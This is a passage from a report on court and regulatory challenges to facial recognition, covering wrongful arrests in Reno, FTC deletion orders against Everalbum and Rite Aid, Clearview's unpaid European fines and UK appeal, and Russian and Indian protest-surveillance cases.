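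Osorio's complaint also relies on Florence's police policy, which treats a match only as a lead. Under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, a match likewise does not establish probable cause. Officers don't violate the Constitution merely by breaking a department rule, but an officer who knew the rule will find it harder to explain why he didn't tell the magistrate that he had only a match.

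### Reno and the casino's match

Jason Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, was on a break at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 when the casino's facial recognition system matched him with a man banned for sleeping there. Security staff stopped him and police arrested him for trespassing. He had several forms of identification, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer, Richard Jager, suspected that someone at the licensing agency had helped him get false papers. Jager's sergeant told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could establish Killinger's identity, and the fingerprints showed he was not the banned man. Jager trusted the software over the documents, unlike the London officers who doubted a false match and did not arrest Shaun Thompson.

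Killinger sued the casino separately because the constitutional limits on arrest do not normally bind a private business. The casino settled for an undisclosed sum. The remaining case tests how far police can rely on a match from a business. Officers may generally act on information from a credible witness, and Reno's police seem to have treated the casino's software as such a witness. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager described accepting matches from reputable businesses as the department's custom, and that the department had no policy on facial recognition.

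The casino's system had reported a "100%" match. That figure is at most a similarity score, not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. Officers who accept a casino's alert probably don't know the system's settings or error rates, which police can at least learn when they run their own searches.

Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that he had needed corroboration. *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, from the local news site Our Town Reno, reports that Judge Miranda Du nevertheless granted him qualified immunity for the arrest. He still faces other claims, including malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence. His admission didn't count against immunity because the test is whether the law was clear in 2023.

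Du allowed Killinger to add the city to the case in March 2026. Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project have since backed him, and that the city's liability depends on its training. Killinger alleges that officers made thousands of unlawful arrests based on matches. Many of those arrested were presumably the right people, but he argues that an arrest on a match alone is unlawful even if the match is correct. If the court agrees, he could use all those arrests to prove a custom.

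The city could cite *Arrington-Bey v. City of Bedford Heights* (2017), in which the appeals court that covers Michigan and Kentucky held that a city cannot be deliberately indifferent to a right that courts have not yet clearly established. That ruling does not bind courts in Nevada, but if they followed it, the legal uncertainty that protected Jager would also protect his employer.

### Why a past arrest rarely leads to an injunction

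Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons in 1976 over a broken tail light. He said an officer choked him unconscious although he had not resisted. He sued for damages and for an injunction limiting chokeholds to situations that threatened death or serious injury, and a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned it five to four, because a past injury does not by itself give someone standing to stop future conduct. To show a real and immediate threat, Lyons would have had to establish that he was likely to encounter the police again, and that officers either always choked people in such encounters or had the city's authority to do so.

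Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that nobody could meet this test, because nobody can know that he will be the next person an officer chokes. The test is just as hard to meet for people arrested after a false match. Even if the 15 known cases, which span about seven years, were only 1% of the true number, an average American adult's risk of such an arrest would be less than one in a million per year. The risk is presumably higher for someone whom the software has already confused with a suspect, but a claimant would also have to show that officers would again fail to check the match. ODIA's collective suit helped in Buenos Aires, but a class action would not help here, because at least one named claimant must face the threat personally.

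Killinger might have a better argument than most. He looks like someone on the casino's list, so the system would probably match him again if he went back. Jager has described arrests on such matches as the department's custom, which comes close to the city authorisation that Lyons could not show. But Killinger would need a genuine intention to return, and Reno could point out that Jager has since had training and has testified that he would act differently.

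The next test may come from Florida. Police in Jacksonville Beach accused Dillon of trying to lure a child in their city, more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that he had never been there and that the accusation resulted from a false match and a photo lineup tainted by that match. Recording Law reports that he wants compensation and an injunction on how the agencies use facial recognition. The distance weakens his claim that the same police will arrest him again, but he can answer that it did not protect him the first time, because a search of stored photographs can pick out someone who has never been near the crime.

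Williams did not have to win this argument, because Detroit agreed to change its rules. A city facing a trial, legal fees and possible further claims has reason to agree, and a judge can then enforce terms that *Lyons* might have prevented her from imposing. But the agreement binds only the city that signs it. Reno police, who arrested Killinger more than three years after Detroit police arrested Williams, still had no policy on facial recognition in 2026.

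## Bans and deletion orders that began with regulators

Robert Williams could sue Detroit only because its police had already arrested him. A regulator doesn't have to wait for a victim to come forward, and some of the strictest orders against facial recognition have come from consumer and data protection agencies. One US agency barred a national pharmacy chain from using the technology for five years and made a photo company destroy models it had trained on its users' pictures. European agencies have ordered Clearview to delete its facial data on people in their countries. Courts usually get involved later, to approve, review or enforce these orders.

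### Everalbum and the models behind the photos

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in facial recognition cases because it has no facial recognition statute to enforce. The ban covers most companies but not police forces.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they switched the feature on. But the feature came on automatically, with no way to turn it off, for everyone outside the European Union and three US states with biometric privacy laws (Illinois, Texas and Washington). The company also kept the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. It had combined faces from the app with publicly available images to develop facial recognition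 technology, which was marketed as Paravision.

The FTC announced its complaint against Everalbum and a proposed settlement in January 2021, received two public comments and voted 4–0 to finalise the settlement that May. No judge took part, because a settlement of this kind binds the company once the commissioners approve it. The agency goes to court only if it believes the company has broken the terms, and it can then ask for civil penalties. The settlement required Everalbum to get express consent before using facial recognition on anyone's photos, delete the photos of users who had left the service, and destroy the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos.

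The last requirement matters because deleting the training photos does not undo the training, which adjusts millions of numbers in the model until it gives similar templates to pictures of the same face. Engineers have no dependable way to remove the effect of one group of photos from a finished model, so the company has to discard it and train another on data it may lawfully use. In 2019, the FTC had made a similar demand of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook data.

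A deletion order does less harm to a company that has a replacement model. Everalbum had closed the Ever app in August 2020, according to JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology*. The company said it had since released a newer model that used none of the app's photos. If so, the order probably did it little harm. A company whose only model depended on the unlawful data would lose its product.

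### Rite Aid's five-year ban

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC accused it of doing so recklessly. Rite Aid's watchlist held tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The software produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched a customer with someone staff had added to the list after an incident thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Employees followed customers, searched them, called the police or accused them of theft in front of friends and family.

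In its complaint, the agency mainly faulted Rite Aid for not testing the software's accuracy before using it, not asking its suppliers whether anyone else had, and not tracking false matches afterwards. It also said that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones.

The FTC filed the case in a federal court in Pennsylvania together with a settlement that Rite Aid had already accepted while denying wrongdoing. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later used any automated biometric system to track customers or flag them as security risks, it would have to tell the people it enrolled, answer their complaints in writing and stop if it could not control the system's risks. Because Rite Aid was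 bankrupt, both the bankruptcy court and the district court had to approve the terms.

A customer whom staff had wrongly accused in one shop would have struggled to get such an order under *Lyons*, and the Illinois Act would not have helped her in Pennsylvania. The FTC needed no individual claimant and could combine false matches from hundreds of stores. To prove an unfair practice, it would have had to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The case settled, so no judge decided whether the agency could have proved this.

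The ban only prevented a return to the software, though. Rite Aid said it had stopped using it more than three years earlier, when a pilot ended, according to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*. After a second bankruptcy, Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left. The FTC is not bound by the rules on standing, but it still acted only after eight years of use and three more of disuse.

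### Who checks that a model is gone

Everalbum had to confirm to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the photos and the models, and it had to submit a compliance report after a year. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, argued that this report should be public, and the FTC agreed, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify the company's compliance every year.

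Lying in such a statement is a crime, which gives executives a strong reason to be careful, but the statement is still the company's own account, and outsiders have little to compare it with. An engineer can copy a model file in minutes, and the company holds the records of where the copies went. Someone who tests the product can't easily tell a retrained model from the old one, because two good models will agree about most faces. Researchers can sometimes estimate whether a particular picture was in a model's training data, but they need access to the model and get only a probability.

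Rite Aid had to direct third-party suppliers to delete images and the algorithms they had developed from those images. An instruction from a customer is weaker than an order the FTC could enforce against the supplier itself.

Rite Aid's history shows how long a breach can go unpunished. Since 2010, the company had been under an FTC data security order that required it to make sure its contractors protected personal data. In 2023, the agency alleged that Rite Aid had carried out many of its checks on contractors orally and had no documents to back them up. A regulator that brings charges over missing paperwork only 13 years after its order may well miss a copied model. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a decision to stop an AI system. The same right would help in checking afterward whether the system is really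 gone.

### Clearview's unpaid fines in Europe

Clearview gave up most of its private customers in the United States to settle the ACLU's case, but it has mostly ignored the authorities in Europe. Privacy groups filed coordinated complaints in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria in May 2021, and Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records that all five regulators found the company's practices unlawful. All but the Austrian regulator also fined it, and in 2024 the Netherlands imposed the largest fine.

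| Country | Main decisions | Fines | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022: fine, order to delete | €20 million | Nothing by April 2025 |
| Greece | July 2022: fine, ban on collection, order to delete | €20 million | Nothing by April 2025 |
| France | December 2021: order to stop and delete; October 2022: fine; April 2023: penalty for not complying | €25.2 million | Nothing by April 2025 |
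| Netherlands | May 2024: fine and four orders to end the breaches | €30.5 million | Nothing by April 2025 |
| Britain | May 2022: fine, order to stop and delete | £7.55 million | Appeal still running |

The fines from the four EU countries total €95.7 million. The Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid none of this, as Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) reports. The Dutch authority also threatened up to €5.1 million more if Clearview did not end the breaches.

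The regulators can't collect the fines because Clearview has no offices or assets in the European Union, and no treaty obliges the United States to enforce a European administrative fine. They have also had trouble delivering their decisions. Greece sent its decision through diplomatic channels to its consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address, but nobody from the company came to receive it. In April 2025, more than three years after the Italian fine, an Italian commissioner, Guido Scorza, sought the FTC's help with formal notification and hoped that a US judge might then order Clearview to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

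Even with a treaty, regulators might not collect the money, since the mediator in Clearview's US class action had found the company unable to pay far smaller sums. The Greek authority seems to have expected this, as officials told Solomon that it chose the maximum fine for its symbolic value.

Ignoring a regulator does have legal consequences. Clearview never objected to the Dutch decision, so it can no longer appeal, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). The Dutch authority also treated the company's disregard of earlier European sanctions as a sign that it was breaking the law deliberately, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). But losing the right to appeal matters little to a company when nobody can collect its fines.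 Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and "unenforceable", and so far he has been right that it can't be enforced.

The authorities have therefore looked for people they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they would face penalties if they used Clearview, and began investigating whether its directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian digital rights group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. European data protection law allows countries to add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some breaches. Unlike a regulator with an unpaid fine, prosecutors can pursue individuals across the EU, so a manager who travelled to Europe could risk arrest. Executives may respond more to that risk than they have to the fines, although it depends on an Austrian prosecutor taking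 up the case.

The French order requires Clearview to delete data on people located in France, whatever their nationality. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that deleting French residents' data was impossible because nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is a French citizen. But the company had shown that it could sort pictures by place. After the Illinois settlement, it blocked searches of photos with location data from Illinois and stopped making templates from pictures on websites whose addresses contained words such as "Chicago".

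These filters catch only some of the pictures. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that 2% of the images in its database carried location data, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). A photo of a Parisian on an American website, with no location data, would get through. Clearview can probably remove a good part of a country's faces but can't prove that it has removed them all, and a regulator would have to search the database to prove that some remain.

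Any deletion would also be out of date almost at once unless Clearview stopped collecting images. In 2022 it was adding an estimated 75 million images a day. Its database grew from more than 20 billion images that October to a claimed 60 billion three years later, while the European orders were in force.

### The British fight over "monitoring"

Britain is the only one of these countries where Clearview appealed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, proposed a fine of just over £17 million but reduced it to £7,552,800 in its final decision in May 2022. It also ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. British police and other clients made 721 trial searches between June 2019 and March 2020, but by 2022 Clearview had no British customers or office.

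The main dispute in the case has been whether British law applies. Data protection law covers a foreign company if its processing of people's data is "related to" the monitoring of their behaviour in the UK. The law excludes some state activities, such as national security. Clearview sells to police and security agencies abroad, so it argued that it was outside the law on both counts.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, cancelled the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose work it held to be outside the law's scope. The tribunal accepted that these customers monitored people's behaviour. It reasoned that a description of behaviour usually contains a verb, so identifying a face isn't enough to count as monitoring, but search results can also reveal where someone was, whom they were with, what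 they do for a living or whether police have arrested them. Clearview itself only sorted faces by similarity, which the tribunal called an automated mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about behaviour, but this work was still closely connected with its customers' monitoring. A narrower reading would let any company avoid the law by leaving the monitoring to somebody else.

Three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed that result in October 2025. They held that the exclusion covers activities that EU states kept under their own control when they gave powers to the Union, and that a private company does not qualify for it by selling to foreign governments. They also read "monitoring" more broadly, to include automatically collecting, sorting and storing people's data with a view to profiling them later, even if no human watches anyone. The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal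 to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the court has to decide:

- whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK;
- whether, if only its customers do, its processing relates to their monitoring;
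- whether serving foreign states takes that processing outside the law.

Privacy International, which intervened on the regulator's side, told the court that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself monitors people, whoever its customers are, because the company does not claim that its own activities share its customers' immunity. This is an opponent's account of Clearview's case, but the logic is sound.

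Burt reports that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and says a deletion order could end its business. The second claim is somewhat plausible, because if a court required Clearview to be certain that no British faces remained, it would have to discard many pictures whose origin it could not establish. An order requiring only reasonable efforts, like the steps Clearview took for Illinois, would be much less dangerous to the company.

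No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. Four and a half years after the fine, the British tribunals have ruled only on whether the regulator could impose it. Under British law a company normally doesn't have to obey an enforcement notice while its appeal is pending, so the litigation has delayed the order. An interim injunction would have taken effect at once. Even if the regulator wins on every point, it will still have to collect the money and verify the deletion in the United States, which its European counterparts have failed to do.

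### Provincial orders in Canada

Canadian judges have ruled on the merits sooner. In December 2021 the privacy commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in their provinces without consent and to delete those it had. Clearview had left the Canadian market in 2020, after police forces there tried its service. It challenged the orders in British Columbia and Alberta, arguing that provincial law did not apply to a US company.

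The Supreme Court of British Columbia, a trial court despite its name, upheld that province's order in December 2024. Clearview had collected facial images of people in the province and marketed its service there, and the judge considered this connection strong enough for provincial law to apply. The commissioner had required only the company's best efforts, and the Illinois measures undercut its argument that it could do nothing.

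In May 2025 Alberta's Court of King's Bench also accepted that the commissioner could regulate Clearview and had reasonably found its purpose unacceptable. But the free speech defence that had failed in Illinois partly succeeded in Alberta. The judge held that part of the province's privacy law restricted free expression too much, because it required consent to collect most material from the public internet, even for ordinary search engines. He struck out the words that made the exception for published information so narrow, but this did not clear Clearview.

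These rulings settle whether a province may issue such an order, but they give much less indication of whether Clearview will obey it. A regulator can also drop a case that a determined claimant would have continued. In 2021, Australia's regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and destroy those it held. In August 2024, it announced that further action was not warranted, without saying that Clearview had complied.

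### Bunnings and the second opinion

Australia's regulator had more leverage over Bunnings, a hardware chain with shops and assets in the country. Between 2018 and 2021, Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores to compare everyone who came in with a database of people it considered high-risk. The Privacy Commissioner ruled in November 2024 that this broke the law. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the main findings. Customers had not consented, and many did not know about the scanning because signs were unclear or missing. Bunnings had no clear policy on the data and had not trained its staff properly. The commissioner accepted that the technology might reduce theft and violence, but considered scanning thousands of customers disproportionate to the problem.

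Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider the merits of an official decision, unlike a court that only checks whether the decision was lawful. On 4 February 2026 the tribunal reversed the most important part of the decision. Australian privacy law lets organisations collect sensitive data without consent in some situations, including to deal with serious threats or unlawful activity, and the tribunal held that Bunnings's use qualified. It upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly told customers or been open about how it managed their data. According to the OAIC, the regulator's office, the company should also have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

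The remaining defects were much like those in the British and Argentine cases, which an operator can repair with better signs and documents. Biometric Update's *Partial tribunal victory allows Bunnings to keep facial recognition system* notes that the retailer does not have to switch its system off. The commissioner had weighed the benefits of a large scanning operation against its intrusion, which the English judges in the London case were never asked to do. But a tribunal with the same power came to the opposite conclusion. Bunnings, unlike Clearview, had good reason to contest the commissioner's decision, because the regulator could have enforced it.

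The regulator, which had won part of the case, rewrote its guidance for shops and other busy public places to reflect the ruling. It reads the ruling as setting a high bar for facial recognition. OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* says the new version also explains how the exceptions to consent work. Australian retailers can now see what the regulator will look for, but the guidance does not have the force of law. A retailer that disagrees can ask the tribunal to decide, as Bunnings did.

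## Challenges in Russia and India

Alena Popova, a Russian women's rights activist, went to court over Moscow's facial recognition cameras in 2019 and again in 2020. No Moscow court overruled the city, and the cameras stayed on through both cases. Nikolay Glukhin, another Moscow protester, won a judgment against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, but nearly ten months after the country had left the European Convention on Human Rights. In India, the Hyderabad police took a year to answer a petition against their facial recognition software.

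### Popova's two suits

In April 2018 Popova stood alone outside the Russian parliament to protest against sexual harassment, and a court fined her 20,000 roubles for breaking the rules on demonstrations. The evidence included stills from surveillance video with her face magnified 32 times, according to *Moscow Smart City* (2023), a law review article on the city's cameras. She believed police had used facial recognition to identify her. In October 2019 she sued the Moscow police and the city's Department of Information Technologies, which manages the cameras. She argued they were processing biometric data without the written consent that Russian law generally requires, and asked the court to ban the technology in Moscow and order her data deleted.

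The defendants replied that she had no proof. A city official told the court that police had identified her on the spot, as Sherwin and Barysheva (2019) report in *Russian court rejects facial recognition technology ban*. Human Rights Watch's *Russian Activist Fights Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) also says police detained her on the spot, so this part of her case was weak. The city's lawyers were less convincing when they said the cameras served not only to identify citizens but also to find snow near apartment buildings, according to Interfax's *Court declines suit against Moscow authorities contesting legality of facial recognition system*, because this conceded that identifying citizens was one of the cameras' purposes. Judge Marina Ivanova found Popova's evidence insufficient and dismissed the suit on 6 November 2019.

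In January 2020 the Moscow City Court rejected her appeal, holding that the video of her was not biometric data because nobody had used it to identify her. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2021) reports that Moscow courts have accepted the city's claim that it stores anonymous images and the police do the identifying. The camera operator therefore needs no consent, and anyone who sues the police must prove that they ran a search, which they don't have to record.

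The court's definition of biometric data was reasonable. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, also counts pictures as biometric data only when software processes them in a way that can single out one person. But by then more than 3,000 Moscow cameras were sending footage to such software. In *Bridges*, the English judges held that scanning a face interferes with private life even if the software discards the result at once, so it would not have mattered whether the police found a match.

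Popova's second suit avoided the problem of proof. She brought it with Vladimir Milov, an opposition politician, over an authorised rally in September 2019 where they had demonstrated with at least 20,000 others. They said everyone had to pass through metal detectors with cameras at eye level. Their lawyer, Kirill Koroteev, said a city official confirmed at a hearing in January 2020 that facial recognition had been used at the rally, according to Human Rights Watch's *Moscow's Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged* (2020). They asked the court to ban the technology at protests and order the city to delete the data.

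The Tverskoy District Court dismissed the case on 3 March 2020, ruling that the city had acted lawfully. *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Facial Recognition Over Privacy Claims* (Moscow Times, 2020) reports that the system had stayed in operation throughout and that the authorities were using it to check on people in coronavirus quarantine. In June the Moscow City Court ordered a retrial, but the city did not wait for it, and by September 2020 all of its roughly 175,000 cameras had live facial recognition.

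Anna Kuznetsova had better evidence than Popova had in her first case, but she also lost. She paid 16,000 roubles on the black market for a record of her own movements around Moscow over several days, which showed that the system could track a named person and that someone with access was selling the results. *Moscow Smart City* summarises a review of her case and Popova's two by Koroteev and another lawyer, Damir Gainutdinov, who found that the courts had refused each time to apply personal data law to street cameras. Such claims had already become harder by the time the court ruled on Kuznetsova's in December 2020, because a federal law had let Moscow officials depart from personal data rules since July of that year, as part of a five-year experiment with AI.

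### A cardboard figure on the metro

Popova and Milov took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in July 2020. Glukhin had applied six months earlier. The resulting judgment, *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), was the court's first on facial recognition, according to Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez's *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*.

On 23 August 2019 Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the case. The next day, police from an anti-extremism unit monitoring the internet found pictures and a video of the journey on a public Telegram channel. They recognised a station in the video, collected footage from the metro's cameras and by 26 August had Glukhin's name and home address. On 30 August they arrested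 him at a metro station. He said officers told him facial recognition cameras had spotted him.

Glukhin's offence was failing to give notice of the protest. A lone demonstrator in Russia does not have to notify the authorities unless he uses a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the trial court decided that the cardboard figure was one because it had a prop. It fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €283. He argued on appeal that his offence was only administrative, so the police had broken the law by using investigative powers that Russian legislation reserves for crimes. The Moscow City Court upheld the conviction.

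### How the court inferred a secret search

Glukhin couldn't prove that police had used facial recognition. The European judges accepted that they had, first to identify him from the Telegram pictures and then to find him on the metro, for several reasons taken together:

- Police identified him in under two days from pictures that contained nothing to show who he was.
- Their report attributed this to "operational-search activities" without specifying any.
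- The Russian government did not deny using facial recognition, even though the court asked about it directly.
- The government defended the arrest by citing a decree that requires metro cameras able to identify wanted people, which the judges read as an implicit admission.
- OVD-Info, a Russian human rights media project, had documented many similar cases.

The judges also took into account that Russian law did not require police to record such searches or tell the person concerned. Otherwise, a government would benefit from keeping no records, as Moscow's had in Popova's first case.

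The inference is sound on these facts, but it depended on the absence of any other explanation. Popova's first suit might have failed even in Strasbourg, because police said they had identified her in person. In a case like Glukhin's, a government could claim that an informer recognised the applicant, and the court would have little evidence to check that against. The reasoning also helps only people whom the police go on to find, since someone who was scanned but never stopped has no unexplained arrest to point to. Bridges was in that position and could proceed only because South Wales Police chose not to dispute his account.

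### The breaches and the award

The court ruled unanimously on 4 July 2023 that Russia had breached Article 10, which protects free expression. Its reasons were that Glukhin's protest was peaceful and disrupted nothing, and that the Russian courts had considered only that he had broken a rule.

The judges strongly doubted that Russian law met Article 8's quality of law requirement, under which a power must be clear, foreseeable and guarded against arbitrary use. The law allowed biometric processing "in connection with the administration of justice", with no limits on the type of offence or the people police could target. But the judges decided the case on a different ground, holding that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester over a minor offence was not necessary in a democratic society. They added that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification.

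That makes the ruling more useful to claimants than *Bridges* in one respect. South Wales Police could fix the breach by rewriting its policy, but better drafting would not have justified what the Moscow police did to Glukhin. The judges deliberately decided only his case and left open whether facial recognition can be justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, therefore reads the judgment as treating the technology as highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights.

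The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 for legal costs. It did not order Russia to delete his pictures, change its law or shut down any system. The judges quoted Council of Europe guidelines that raise the possibility of a moratorium on live facial recognition in public places until a full analysis has been done, but they relied on them only in assessing how intrusive the technology is.

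### A judgment Russia could ignore

Russia stopped being a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022. The court can still rule on events before that date, and Russia is still formally bound to pay any compensation it awards. But the Russian government stopped communicating with the court in March 2022. That June, President Putin signed a law under which Strasbourg judgments no longer give people grounds to appeal Russian court decisions, so Glukhin could not use his victory to overturn the fine.

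The European Court of Human Rights still decides cases about events before 16 September 2022, when Russia's membership of the Convention ended. In *Case of Grabetskaya and Others v. Russia* (2025), a committee of three judges ruled on 20 applicants' cases together and treated *Glukhin* as well-established case law. One applicant, Marta Davydova, had joined an anti-war protest in Moscow on 8 March 2022. Police identified her with facial recognition and arrested her three days later. The court awarded her €4,000 for that and two other breaches. The Moscow City Court had rejected her appeal the day before Russia's membership ended. People identified by facial recognition at events since then cannot bring a claim in Strasbourg.

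### Protesters, journalists and draftees

Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition by 2022. The clearest change for protesters has been that police can detain them after a protest instead of during it. OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* counts 219 detentions after protests across Russia in 2018, usually of one or two people per event. *Moscow Smart City* reports at least 454 in 2021. Police took people from workplaces and university classes, and one from a school lesson. Nobody can tell how many of them police identified using facial recognition, because the case files rarely mention it.

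In 2022 the Moscow metro's system also flagged a journalist by matching him with a social media picture of him covering an anti-war protest months earlier. Police held him for several hours, according to Biometric Update's *Russia uses its facial recognition system to show reporters who's the boss*.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the authorities also used the system to find men for the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites reports that, in about a month, police detained at least seven men whom the cameras had flagged. The following spring, Moscow's chief enlistment officer, Maxim Loktev, confirmed that the city was using its cameras to look for conscripts, according to Meduza's *Moscow chief draft officer says authorities using facial recognition cameras* (2023). During the spring 2025 draft, police worked from lists and used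 CCTV to identify most of the men they detained, according to *Conscription quotas and raids* from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA).

A conscript who goes to court may make his position worse. The Civil Alliance of Russia, a rights group, says that when a man contests his draft order, enlistment offices flag him in government databases as if he were evading service, so the cameras can pick him out. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Drafts* (2025) describes a 19-year-old client of the group whom police detained on the metro in this way and took to a conscription centre, which was reportedly holding about 20 others in the same position. This is the group's account, but it fits what officials have admitted about the cameras. An appeal does little to protect a man if the army can take him before a judge hears it, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera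 shy* (2025) reports that enlistment offices sometimes force men to begin service on the day police bring them in, although the rules forbid completing all the steps in one day.

The system also misidentifies people. Russia's database includes Ukrainians it wants to arrest, and in 2026 police in St Petersburg detained a rock singer whom the software had matched with the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest* (2026) reports that a document check revealed the error.

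### A photograph in Hyderabad

On 19 May 2021, during a partial coronavirus lockdown, eight to ten police officers stopped S.Q. Masood, a social activist, on his way home in Hyderabad, in the Indian state of Telangana. They told him to take off his mask for a picture. He refused, and they photographed him anyway, as The Wire's *Telangana HC Issues Notice on PIL Challenging Use of Facial Recognition Technology* recounts. He wrote to the police commissioner to object and, after getting no answer, petitioned the Telangana High Court that December to stop the state's police from using facial recognition.

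Masood did not know whether anyone had run his picture through the software. This mattered less than it had for Popova, because he brought a public interest case, which Indian courts let citizens file on behalf of the public. *Telangana HC issues notice in challenge to FRT*, by the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group that helped draft the petition, lists its grounds: no law authorises the police to use the technology, its use is unnecessary and disproportionate, and nothing prevents misuse. These grounds follow the approach of the Indian Supreme Court, which in 2017 recognised privacy as a constitutional right that the state can limit only by law and only in proportion to a legitimate aim. The petition also argued that unproven benefits to policing could not make up for the lack of a law.

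On 3 January 2022, the High Court asked the state to respond. The police commissioner, C.V. Anand, answered a year later that facial recognition was a standalone tool for identifying suspected criminals and missing people, and that existing laws allowed it, according to MediaNama (2023) and South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance* (2023). He also denied that it was connected to the city's CCTV network, as The News Minute's *No mass surveillance using facial recognition in Hyderabad, top cop tells HC* reports.

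If that is accurate, the Hyderabad system resembles British searches of stored images more than it does the Moscow cameras. But that doesn't answer Masood's complaint, because officers who photograph people in the street can search for their faces without using CCTV. The court also had only the commissioner's word. In Buenos Aires, officials gave Judge Gallardo similar assurances about what their system contained, and an examination of the data later contradicted several of them.

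The case was still undecided when Anand replied, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled since. Delay helps the police as much as a favourable judgment would, because they can keep searching in the meantime. Masood had asked for a complete stop, which is hard to get early in a case. A narrower interim request, such as an order that police stop photographing people they don't suspect of anything, might have had a better chance.

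### What the claimants gained

These suits did make officials disclose information. A Moscow official admitted in court that the city had scanned a rally, and the Hyderabad police had to give an account of their software that later evidence could disprove. But having to disclose information can also lead officials to reveal less later. Koroteev and Gainutdinov suggest that the Russian authorities avoid discussing how they use facial recognition partly to prevent courts from building case law. Pi and colleagues list delay and avoiding scrutiny among the standard ways institutions respond to challenges over AI.

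Records of unsuccessful cases were later useful. OVD-Info compiled its report from hundreds of detentions, many of which ended with Russian courts fining the protesters. The European judges relied on that report to conclude that police had probably used facial recognition to find Glukhin too. Luck or good detective work could explain a single arrest soon after a protest, but it is a much less plausible explanation for hundreds of them.

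*Glukhin* is most useful as a precedent outside Russia. Courts in the countries that remain in the Convention system have to take it into account, including its approach to proof. It could do little for Thompson and Carlo in London, because they challenged only the clarity of the police's rules, while Glukhin won on necessity. It would help far more if police in a Convention country used facial recognition to trace someone after a peaceful protest. That person would be suing a government that normally pays what the European Court of Human Rights awards and still has to answer the court's questions.

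## How often courts stop AI systems and how long the orders last

The Moscow courts gave Popova no relief, while ODIA's case has kept a whole city's search system off for years. Individual cases can't show which outcome is more common. Three studies from 2026 help, but only one counts court orders and none measures how long the orders last.

### Court orders among 1,213 incidents

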